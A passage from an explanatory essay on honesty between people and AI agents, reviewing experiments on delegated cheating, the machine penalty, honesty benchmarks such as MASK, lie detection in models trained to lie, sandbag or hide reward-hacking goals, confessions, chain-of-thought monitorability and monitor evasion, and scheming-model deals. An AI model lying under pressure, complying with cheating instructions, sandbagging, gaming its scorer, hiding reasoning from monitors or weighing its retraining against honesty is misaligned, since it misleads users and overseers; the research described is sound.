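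The experiment would have to be large. If 10% of sellers normally lied about a known fault and the warning reduced this to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 advertisements from sellers who knew about the detector, and as many from sellers who didn't, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more because sellers in the same city may behave alike. The experiment would also have to last for months, because sellers might be careful at first and return to lying once they saw how much the detector missed.

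## How people behave when they deal with or through AI systems

Unlike a lie detector, an honest AI system might make people honest without threatening to catch them lying. If a buyer's AI agent always kept its word, the seller might feel that he should keep his, or he might notice that honest sellers got more business. But he might also find it easier to lie to a program than to a person, or have his own agent lie for him. Researchers have looked for each of these effects, mostly in games played for small sums.

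### Leaving the lie to an agent

People often pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to think of themselves as liars. An AI agent may remove this restraint, because its owner can get a false statement from it without asking for one. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with die rolls. Participants watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report for them.

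| Who reported, and how | What a participant did to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported numbers higher than the rolls | 95% |
| A program following rules | Told it which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Chose training data in which the reports exceeded the rolls | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Turned a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

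The figures come from two experiments with about 1,400 participants. In the first, people assigned to a program had to use it. In the second, they could report the rolls themselves instead, and about half did. The honesty rates of those who still used the program were much the same as in the first experiment.

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. It also fell among people who had to write a rule for every false report, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected.

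The 15% figure probably makes the effect of the dial look too large. Only the last of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who chose at random would have been classified as honest one time in seven. If the settings were evenly spaced, moving the dial by one would have added only about four cents. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Vague instructions seem to encourage cheating, but the size of the effect depends on how one counts cheating.

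AI systems also make it harder to say who lied. A seller who tells his AI agent to "get the best price you can" has said nothing false. If the agent then calls worn brakes new, it may have no belief about the brakes. But if the seller expected such false claims and hoped buyers would believe them, he meant to deceive them, so he was dishonest even though he said nothing about the brakes himself.

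Most AI agents now take instructions in ordinary language. In a further experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions telling a person and a language model how to report the rolls. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they asked for no more of it from the model than from the person.

However, the AI models were much more likely than human agents to follow instructions to cheat. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this experiment and a later one about tax, even though refusing cost them money. In the tax experiment, participants declared their earnings from a sorting task, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models followed about 60% of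 the requests to declare nothing.

Fifty-five of the 390 participants, or 14%, asked the machine to cheat to the maximum. Among 1,000 similar people, about 141 would make that request. Human agents would carry out 35 to 56 of these requests, while machines that complied 95% of the time would carry out about 134. Replacing human agents with these machines would therefore more than double the number of completely false reports, even if nobody became more willing to ask for them.

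Köbis and colleagues also tried adding reminders to the instructions. In the die-roll task, the three newer models still complied most of the time after a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, stopped most of the cheating. Such specific bans are hard to use in general because someone has to foresee every kind of lie. All four models are now out of date, and current ones may refuse more often. But the changes in people's behavior in the first two experiments did not depend on any language model, because the programs there followed simple formulas.

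A developer may also lose customers because of refusals. In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

Delegation can make people behave better as well as worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more prosocially through agents in a game where a group faces a loss unless its members contribute enough. One possible reason is that when an agent follows a fixed plan, its owner can't give in to temptation halfway through. The form of the instructions may matter too, since an owner who has to choose a contribution in advance can't easily claim not to know what the agent will do.

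### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

People also ask AI systems what they should do. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point was worth £0.50, and one participant in ten received the money. Before rolling, most participants read short advice that urged them either to be honest or to lie. People wrote some of the advice, and GPT-J, a small language model trained on the human advice, wrote the rest. Honest reports would average 3.5. The table covers participants who didn't know whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice.

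| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 21% |
| Be honest (AI) | 4.01 | 22% |
| Be honest (human) | 3.93 | 19% |
| Lie (AI) | 4.60 | 32% |
| Lie (human) | 4.59 | 39% |

Without advice, participants exaggerated by about half a point on average. After AI advice to lie, they exaggerated by 1.1 points, more than twice as much. Advice to be honest made no measurable difference, but the evidence for this second result is weaker, because the experiment's margin of error is wide enough that honest advice could have removed about half of the exaggeration.

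Compared with participants who had read advice to be honest, those who had read advice to lie thought that overstating the roll was more acceptable and more common. Advice to lie may work by giving tempted people an excuse. This would also explain why disclosing the source of the advice didn't help. People who knew that an AI system had written the advice to lie reported an average roll of 4.62, almost the same as those who didn't know, so the excuse seems to have worked just as well when people knew it came from an AI system.

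### Lying to a machine

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal, 2022) compared lying to a person with lying to a machine. According to the summary in *Delegation to artificial agents*, people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with a human, and dishonest people preferred to deal with machines. Cohn and colleagues also found that people were especially reluctant to report unlikely good luck to another person, which suggests that they feared looking like liars, which isn't a concern with a machine. This fits Protte and Djawadi's finding that liars told bigger lies to an automated auditor when they didn't know its rules.

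Dishonest people's preference for dealing with machines could matter as much as the extra cheating. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sellers are dishonest, and each seller can deal with either human buyers or AI agents. If three-quarters of the dishonest sellers and half of the honest ones choose AI agents, 27% of the sellers those agents meet will be dishonest, compared with 11% of those human buyers meet. The AI agents would then have good reason to be warier than human buyers, even if no seller had become less honest.

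In these experiments, the machine only recorded a report. In cooperation games, it can also do things that might earn honesty in return, such as making and keeping promises.

### The machine penalty

People tend to cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. *Delegation to artificial agents* cites March's survey of more than 90 experiments, in which people often acted more selfishly when computer players were present and could often exploit them.

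In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games, and ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of one of the players. ChatGPT has no use for money, but the player it decided for still received the payoff, so anyone who defected against ChatGPT left a person with less.

| Choice | When a person decided for the other side | When ChatGPT did |
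|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Made the usual choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In the fifth game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People also offered less in this game when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept.

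The same people made one decision for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have prompted them to treat the two differently. But a small experiment found a similar gap when people played real rounds against one opponent at a time. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of three opponents, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier for the bicycle trade. Participants believed the opponents were a person, a language model and a program with fixed rules, but GPT-4 Turbo made the choices for all three.

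Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed person, 47.7% with the declared language model and 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the model could respond to what each participant had done in earlier rounds. The participants were also all between 18 and 29, and men accounted for most of the gap. Still, the gap is close to the seven percentage points that Dvorak and colleagues found in a far larger group.

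People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to let them down or because they feel less guilty about not cooperating with it. Experience could correct a mistaken expectation but might not change how guilty they feel. Dvorak and colleagues found signs of both. When ChatGPT decided for a player, participants expected less kindness and said equality between the players mattered less to them. Participants who had used ChatGPT before didn't react noticeably better, and tailoring its decisions to the personality of the player it represented didn't help either.

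### The price of admitting it

When participants in the same experiment didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they treated the other side as well as they treated a known human, even though they expected others to be using ChatGPT. An owner therefore gains by hiding that an agent is an AI. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always cooperates earns an average of 1.68 points if 56% of its partners cooperate and 1.47 if 49% do, so disclosing that it is an AI reduces its earnings by an eighth. Participants seem to have felt some of this pressure, since they handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other side couldn't tell and 38% when it could.

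An agent that passes for a person to win cooperation is dishonest in the sense used here, because its owner intends its silence about being an AI to mislead people. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires disclosure of AI involvement. But such a law puts those who obey it at a disadvantage unless someone can catch those who don't.

People who use AI in their work must also decide whether to disclose it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people or organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those that didn't. They lost even more trust if someone else exposed them. Like a company deciding whether to report a breach, a freelance writer who cares only about keeping clients will stay silent if exposure is unlikely enough. Honest writers who use AI then lose trust that most dishonest ones keep, and readers can infer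 little from a writer's silence.

### When honest partners have time to prove themselves

The penalty might shrink once people discover that machines are reliable. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, tested this in three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and met two "candidates". The round went as follows:

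1. The selector asked both candidates a question, and each replied.
2. The selector gave the 10 points to one candidate or kept them. The chosen candidate received 30 points.
3. Without knowing the selector's decision, both candidates set the number of points they would return if chosen.
4. All three saw what the others had decided, and the selector then met two candidates in a new combination.

Each mixed group had five selectors, five human candidates and five bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots, which had no instructions about strategy, kept their promises more closely than the human candidates and were much more generous. According to Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' earlier report, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, bots with a visible label returned about 19 points on average to the selectors who chose them, while their human competitors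 returned about 12.

In the first two rounds, selectors who could see the labels chose bots 36% of the time and people 53% of the time, although they didn't expect the bots to return less. In the last five of the ten rounds, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39% of the time. They also learned to believe the bots' promises and to discount those of human candidates.

When candidates were unlabeled, selectors chose bots and people about equally often in the shorter games. Selectors could have told the two apart by length, because the bots' replies averaged 120 characters and the humans' 48. Picking the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one. Selectors seem to have attributed the bots' generosity to people and people's meanness to bots. By the last round of the first experiment, they expected about 14 points from human candidates and got fewer than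 10.

The honest bots gained little from their honesty when nobody knew which candidates were bots. Part of the benefit went to less generous people who seemed equally reliable. In a longer, 18-round version, selectors who saw no labels came to prefer bots to people, but many of them also stopped investing. Those who could see the labels moved their money to the bots instead. In this setting, disclosure did less harm in the short run than good in the long run, at least for the bots and the people who chose them.

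The human candidates did less well, and they didn't become more generous, even though they could read the bots' promises and see how much the bots returned. In the first experiment, they returned 11.4 points on average, compared with 12.3 in groups without bots, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, when they began losing business because of the labels, they returned less. This protected their earnings over ten rounds, but in the 18-round version they earned less in the second half.

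Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues point out that no candidate could build a personal reputation. A person who returned more would improve selectors' opinion of all human candidates but bear the cost alone. People with names and public records might have tried harder to match the bots.

### Partners that sometimes break their word

The selectors had a selfish reason to choose reliable bots, because a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma wants a reliable partner to cheat. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*). Defecting therefore earns 1 + *p* more, and this gain is largest when the partner is certain to cooperate.

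In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play this game with other people or with AI agents identified as such, meeting a new partner in each round. Partners exchanged messages twice before choosing. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. "Cooperative" agents tried to help their partner and always kept their promises. "Selfish" agents cared only about their own payoff and often broke their promises. "Fair" agents gave their own interest slightly more weight than the common interest and occasionally broke their promises.

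People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with the cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and least of all with the selfish ones. They also broke their promises more often to agents than to people, and more often to the cooperative agents, which never broke their word, than to the fair ones, which sometimes did. This discouraging result is probably the most direct evidence on whether honest AI partners make people honest.

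Money can't explain much of this, because the gain from defecting rather than cooperating is similar in both cases. By the formula above, it is 2 points against a partner who always cooperates and 1.8 against one who cooperates 80% of the time. More likely, some people saw an agent that gave unconditionally as something to use. When participants were asked how many others had cooperated with the cooperative agents, some expected people to exploit the agents and others expected them to return the favour. People who had played with fair agents expected more cooperation from others than any other group did, and this expectation was the best predictor of whether they cooperated themselves.

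Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with "fair" agents, which broke a few promises, and concluded that agents should reflect the imperfections of human conduct. But the broken promises may not be why people cooperated, because the fair agents also talked differently. They reached agreements to cooperate more often than any other kind of partner, and participants thought their messages clearer and more courteous than those of people. It would be easy to test an agent that spoke like the fair ones but never broke a promise. It could still protect itself by refusing to make a promise when it didn't intend to cooperate. If people cooperated with it as often as with the fair agents, that would show the fair agents hadn't needed to break promises.

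Results from the partner-choice game and the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest that people can learn to trust honest AI systems without learning to treat them well. The seller in Oslo, for example, might come to trust the buyer's agent completely to pay and still send it a bicycle with worn brakes.

### From small groups to large markets

The benefits of disclosure may be harder to get in a large market. A selector saw the results of ten or eighteen rounds within one session. Someone who buys a second-hand bicycle every five years would need fifty years to see the results of ten purchases, and would have to rely on other people's reports in the meantime.

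The label was also more informative than it would be elsewhere, because every bot ran on the same model and nobody had told any of them to cheat. In a real market, owners give the instructions, and many of them may do what participants did with the profit dial. Suppose some bots return 19.2 points and the rest return nothing. A bot is then a better choice on average than a person who returns 12.2 only if at least 64% of bots are generous. If fewer than 52% are, the selector does better to keep the 10 points than to choose a bot. Buyers would need to know whose agent they were dealing with and how it had behaved before, not just that it was an AI.

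Small effects also add up in large populations. In the tax experiment, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. The difference is small for one taxpayer, but at a tax rate of 35% it would reduce tax revenue by about €7 million for every €1 billion of income. AI agents could also increase the total amount of dishonesty by making delegation easier, since people may delegate many reports that they would once have made themselves. However, instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a private conversation with an employee, which could make some owners more careful. Many people may also prefer not to delegate. After trying both, 74% of participants in the experiments with written instructions said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

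The machine penalty may fade as AI partners become ordinary. Dvorak and colleagues found that regular users of ChatGPT reacted much as others did, which gives some reason to doubt that familiarity alone will be enough. But using a chatbot doesn't show people how it behaves when its interests conflict with theirs. Nobody has yet followed the same people through months of dealings with AI partners that could have cheated them but didn't.

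### A study over months

Such a study could recruit online communities of about 50 people who trade favours or small jobs for money over six months. The members would make promises to one another, and the researchers would record which promises they kept. Chance would decide which kind of community each person joined:

- People only.
- People and labelled AI agents that always keep their promises.
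- People and labelled AI agents that keep their promises about as often as people do.

Every member, human or AI, would have a lasting name and a visible record, so that people could benefit from being reliable. In the last month, the researchers would remove the agents from all the communities. If people then kept more promises to one another in the communities that had included honest agents than in those with only people, the agents' example would have made them more honest. If they kept fewer, people would have learned from the agents to rely on machines and to care less about how they treated other people. The researchers could also compare how people treated the agents in the first and fifth months to see whether the machine penalty had faded.

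The study would have to be much larger than those so far. Suppose people normally keep 60% of their promises and honest agents raise this to 65%. If everyone acted independently and the researchers counted one promise per person, they would need about 1,470 people in each kind of community to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. But members of a community influence one another. If differences between communities account for a twentieth of the variation, the researchers would need about 5,100 people in each kind of community, spread across roughly 100 communities. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues had 15 groups in each condition, which was enough to show that selectors changed their minds but may have been too few to detect a small improvement in people's behavior.

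## Whether the honesty of AI systems can be checked

People have to establish that AI agents are honest before they can study how others respond to honest agents, or use one as an auditor or go-between. This is harder than checking facts, because a test of honesty has to compare what a system says with what it believes, and only what it says can be observed directly.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

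A tester can try to learn what a model believes by asking when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of 1,500 examples on this idea. Each example concerns a fact that people can look up, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test works as follows:

1. The model gets a request that gives it a reason to say something false, for example while writing a press statement.
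2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no questions, they also ask two related questions. If the instructions in step 1 already stated the fact, they skip this step.
3. A second language model works out which answer, if any, each reply commits to.
4. A program compares the answers. If the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, that counts as a lie. If the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief, it doesn't.

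In early results, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied least of the ten models in the main comparison, in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often, so a test that measured only accuracy would have made them look more honest.

To check their method, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic procedure matched their labels on 86.4% of them. They also released GPT-4o from its assigned role and asked whether it had just lied. Its answers matched the test's results in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

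The test covers only part of what honesty requires, because it counts false statements but not misleading omissions. The agent that mentioned new brakes in spring but left out their failure in June would pass. Deceptive intent is also inferred from the situation. A model that plays a press officer may only be following instructions, though its press statement will mislead readers whether or not it intends to deceive them.

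A more serious problem is that the neutral answer may itself be a lie. Suppose a developer has trained an agent to say that worn brakes are new, no matter who asks. It will give the same answer with and without pressure, so the test will classify it as honest but mistaken.

### What the current scores mean

By October 2026, the best score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard was 96.28%. Most of the improvement came early, since the best score in Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), a version of the leaderboard from September 2025, was already 96.13%. Not every new model has improved. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.1%.

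*The MASK Benchmark* scores a model by the share of examples in which it doesn't lie, so evasive answers raise the score. Scale Labs reports that models evade or lack a clear belief in about 25% to 35% of examples. A model with the top score may therefore have stated its belief under pressure in only 61% to 71% of examples. An online forum comment on the benchmark proposes counting only clear lies and clear honest answers. This lowers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 73% to 63%, but the top score would fall only to about 94% or 95%, because that model lies in so few examples.

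An automatic judge that disagrees with people on 14% of examples can't reliably separate a model that lies in 4% of cases from one that lies in 5%. The judge may make fewer mistakes now that more answers are plainly honest, but someone would have to check whether it does.

Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models are more honest. *Smarter models lie less*, another forum post, bases the claim in its title on the leaderboard, though it admits that the correlation isn't strong. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* gives early results from an independent test of seven newer models. Most of them fit the old pattern of larger models lying more, but two were far more honest than their training compute would predict and were also among the most accurate. If the full results confirm this, capability alone won't make a model more honest, but developers probably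 can.

High scores on honesty tests are weaker evidence of honesty if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. *Smarter models lie less* warns that a sufficiently capable model could tell fictional scenarios from real ones and pretend to be honest. Models show some signs of recognising tests. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found this model more likely than its recent predecessors to say that it might be in a test, although one set of measurements suggested the opposite. A model that notices a test may not behave differently because of it, but its good results are harder to interpret.

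### Testing methods on deliberately dishonest models

Testing whether a method exposes lies requires models that are known to lie. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) assembled five such cases at Anthropic. Two used the public version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in situations where it often gave false answers. The other three used models trained to lie or to conceal something.

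| Case | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Says something false in an assigned role | Answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harmful purpose | Gives wrong answers to a user who seems to intend harm | Answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password | Gets maths problems wrong unless a password is present | Solves them with the password |
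| Secret instruction | Denies following a coded instruction | Follows the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Denies that it exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers | Reveals the goal in some other contexts |

The model with the hidden goal, for instance, puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong because it learned that the scoring system rewards this. It then gives a false explanation for adding the chocolate.

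Wang and colleagues count any statement that a model believes to be false as a lie, whether or not it means to deceive. Even with this simpler definition, they couldn't always be sure what a model believed. They had the password model solve problems and then write the user's next message. When the solution was wrong, that message pointed out an error 77% of the time, but it also claimed to correct 40% of the right solutions.

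The researchers didn't let any method learn from examples of the lies it was supposed to expose. This makes the comparison realistic, because people most need a test of honesty when they can't check the answers themselves.

The best method was to train the models on examples of honesty in unrelated situations. In one example, a virtual car mechanic is told to play down dangerous faults and assures a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. When the driver asks whether that was honest, the model admits that it wasn't. This training raised the average share of honest answers across the five cases from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on computer code or ordinary web text had much less effect, so the improvement didn't come merely from further training erasing the models' ability to lie.

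Results varied widely around the average. With the best combination, honesty reached about 80% or more in the cases of pressure, harmful purpose and secret instruction. The hidden goal was the hardest to bring out, with prompting alone getting honest answers 10% of the time and honesty training 36%. The starting figure of 27% does not measure how often Claude normally lies, because the researchers chose questions that produced lies. In the case of the harmful purpose, they kept only questions that Claude answered falsely.

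To detect lies, Wang and colleagues showed a model its own conversation and asked whether the conversation contained false statements. They measured success by the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model scored 0.82 on average, and asking after honesty training scored 0.88.

Simple questioning worked surprisingly well on models that had learned to lie. Training a model to tell a particular lie apparently didn't teach it to defend that lie everywhere. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that consistent deception may not arise easily by default. But they didn't try to build a model that would keep up its story in every context, which is the kind buyers and auditors have most reason to fear.

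In most cases, the detectors flagged about 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary requests. Some of these flags were correct, since the answers contained errors. But at that rate, a company that screened a million answers would have about 50,000 to investigate, which is manageable only with further automation.

### Reading internal activity

A language model produces each word by computing layers of numbers called activations. If some pattern in these numbers separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, a detector could read that pattern without relying on the model's own reports.

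Results for this approach conflict. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that simple detectors of this kind can identify 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. Wang and colleagues tried similar detectors on the pressure and hidden-goal cases, got poor results and dropped the method.

The difference in training data probably explains much of this. FAR.AI's detectors were trained on labelled examples of the kind of deception they later had to find, whereas Wang and colleagues' detectors were trained on general statements and then tested on unfamiliar lies. Detectors of human lies generalise poorly in the same way. Wang and colleagues found one internal feature that identified lies perfectly in the harmful-purpose case, but it represented the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and so would be useless elsewhere. They caution that the failed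 methods might do better with more work.

Researchers can also alter a model's activations to make it more honest. Ren and colleagues did this with two versions of Llama 2, an older model, and raised their honesty scores by 7 and 13 percentage points. Instructing the same models to be honest raised the scores by 12 and 9 points. Altering the activations had no clear advantage, and neither method came close to preventing all lies.

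### Training with a lie detector

Developers could also use a detector during training, by having it warn the people who rate a model's answers. The model might then learn to avoid detection instead of telling the truth. FAR.AI tested this with 65,000 simulated conversations, in which simulated raters usually preferred a false answer to a true one unless the detector had flagged the false one.

The outcome depended mainly on the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. Models trained with a highly sensitive detector became mostly honest, while those trained with a weaker one often went on deceiving, and the detector missed most of their lies. The training method also mattered, and keeping the model close to an honest original helped. *Avoiding AI Deception* therefore recommends using only very sensitive detectors in training.

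This resembles Min and Ederer's bicycle dealer, who lied more until the detector caught over half of his lies. But training with a detector carries an extra risk, because it can make the detector unreliable for checking the finished model. A developer who has used one detector for training needs a separate one to check whether the training worked. Outsiders would also need to know which detectors the developer used in training, since a clean result from one of those would be weak evidence that the model is honest.

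### Asking models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to give a model a reason to report its own misconduct. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, OpenAI asked it for a confession. The model had to list the instructions and rules that the answer should have followed, state whether the answer had followed each one, and mention any doubts. During training, a separate system rewarded the confession only for its honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the original answer.

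In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong, and it then confessed that it had missed the target. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" for turning oneself in, except that the model is rewarded for confessing and also keeps its reward for the bad behaviour.

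Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them half the time, and 44% if it broke them one time in ten. OpenAI says that nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

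Another experiment used a judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit this judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the judge of the confessions was just as easy to fool. OpenAI argues that a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a convincing lie. That is plausible for word counts, but it may not hold when a capable model tells a simple lie to a judge that can't see the facts. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

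Confessions would also help some people more than others. If the seller in Oslo tells his agent to describe worn brakes as new and it obeys, the agent has followed his instructions and has something to confess only if a rule also forbids it to deceive buyers. The confession then goes to whoever requests it through the system's controls, more likely the developer or the seller than the buyer.

### Watching models reason

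Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, much as an auditor reads internal emails. How useful this is depends on how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the reasoning contains. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, calls this monitorability.

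Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, did worse on this measure than earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

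OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them, and OpenAI thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

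So Astra may behave better than earlier models while giving outsiders less evidence of why. Its better behavior is a reason to rely on its word, but the reduced evidence is a reason for caution. Tests of conduct can catch an agent that breaks into a computer, regardless of its reasoning. They are less useful for catching a false statement that nobody can check, where its reasoning would have helped most.

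### AI systems dealing with each other

Agents that trade on people's behalf also have to judge what other agents tell them. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some games, each model could send its partner one sentence before every round. The researchers told the models that these messages weren't binding and should be treated with caution.

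Messages made behaviour steadier in most of the 24 combinations of model and setting. Lore and Heydari drew a smooth curve through the average cooperation rate in each round and measured how far the actual rates strayed from it. With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in a business setting, the typical deviation fell from 41 percentage points to less than one. Models that were already steady gained little.

This contradicts the simple prediction that cheap talk changes nothing, but it doesn't show that the messages were honest. On this measure, two agents that promised to cooperate and then defected in every round would get a perfect score for steadiness. Lore and Heydari argue that agents have to be predictable before anyone can make them good. That seems right, but a buyer gains little from knowing that the seller's agent will reliably cheat her.

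Buyl and colleagues found that models' statements about trust were a poor guide to their behaviour. They also found that models became easier to persuade after friendly conversation, or after instructions describing an existing relationship, even though the arguments stayed the same. Three exchanges of small talk were enough. This points to a weakness in AI intermediaries, because a seller's agent might get a better price by chatting pleasantly to the buyer's agent first, without saying anything false. The models were also more willing to invest money with a partner when the stakes were low, so trust in small deals may not predict trust in large ones.

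### What would justify relying on an AI witness

Suppose a marketplace wants an AI witness to tell buyers whether a bicycle is sound, based on photographs, repair records and messages. The marketplace can test whether the witness's statements are true by asking about bicycles that a mechanic has already inspected, without having to settle what the witness believes.

The number of tests needed depends on how much harm a false statement could do. If a witness makes no false statements in *n* independent tests, the marketplace can be 95% confident that the witness's error rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out an error rate of 1% would take about 300 tests with no false statements, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000. A perfect result on all 1,500 MASK examples would rule out only rates above about one lie in every 500 answers.

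This arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble ordinary work and the witness can't tell which cases are tests. The marketplace should therefore mix the inspected bicycles into the witness's normal caseload instead of testing the witness once before launch. Some of the test cases should include pressures it will face in practice, such as a seller who threatens to take his business elsewhere or an agent that tries to win it over with small talk. The count would have to start again after every update to the model.

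The tests should record evasions separately from lies. A witness that declines to answer whenever a bicycle is faulty never lies, but buyers will soon learn that its silence means a fault. If it instead declines at random in a third of cases, it misleads nobody but leaves many buyers without help.

A second witness helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If each overlooks 5% of faults and half of those errors come from a weakness they share, both will miss at least one fault in 40, compared with one in 400 if their errors were independent. The marketplace could measure this on the inspected bicycles, and could sensibly start with models from different developers. Someone other than the developers should run the tests, because Anthropic and OpenAI produced much of the evidence described here about their own models.

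A good record on bicycles is little evidence of reliability on claims that nobody can inspect. For those claims, honesty matters in addition to truthfulness, because a witness with a general disposition to say what it believes should do so in unfamiliar cases too. The evidence that AI systems have such a disposition is still weak. In Anthropic's experiments, honesty training carried over to new situations, but least to questions about a model's own hidden goal. An AI system's word is therefore poor evidence about whom it serves or what it has secretly learned to do. A buyer who wants to know whether a seller's agent has been instructed to mislead her would do better to have the marketplace read the agent's instructions than to ask the agent.

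## Whether AI systems can rely on what humans tell them

If a marketplace has tested its AI witness with disguised cases and later makes it a genuine offer, the witness has reason to suspect another test. AI developers test their models in much the same way, so it is hard for a model to know when its developers mean what they say. Here we can count a model as believing a statement if it acts as though the statement were true, which leaves open whether it really has beliefs.

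### Grounds for doubt

In everyday use, a model rarely has to trust any particular person. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify what users tell it about themselves, and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can answer. But it should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

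This approach doesn't help when a model has to take a risk on a single promise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes such a case, set in March 2028, when AI agents do all of a company's software engineering. The safety team can't tell whether the latest model is secretly working against the company. The company might offer the model money or computing time for evidence of its own misconduct, but the model could lose by accepting if the company used that evidence to retrain or withdraw it.

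Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) gives four reasons why a model might doubt such an offer:

- Developers put models in large numbers of invented situations to train and test them, so the offer may be part of an experiment.
- The model may not be able to tell its developer from a customer who is pretending to be the developer.
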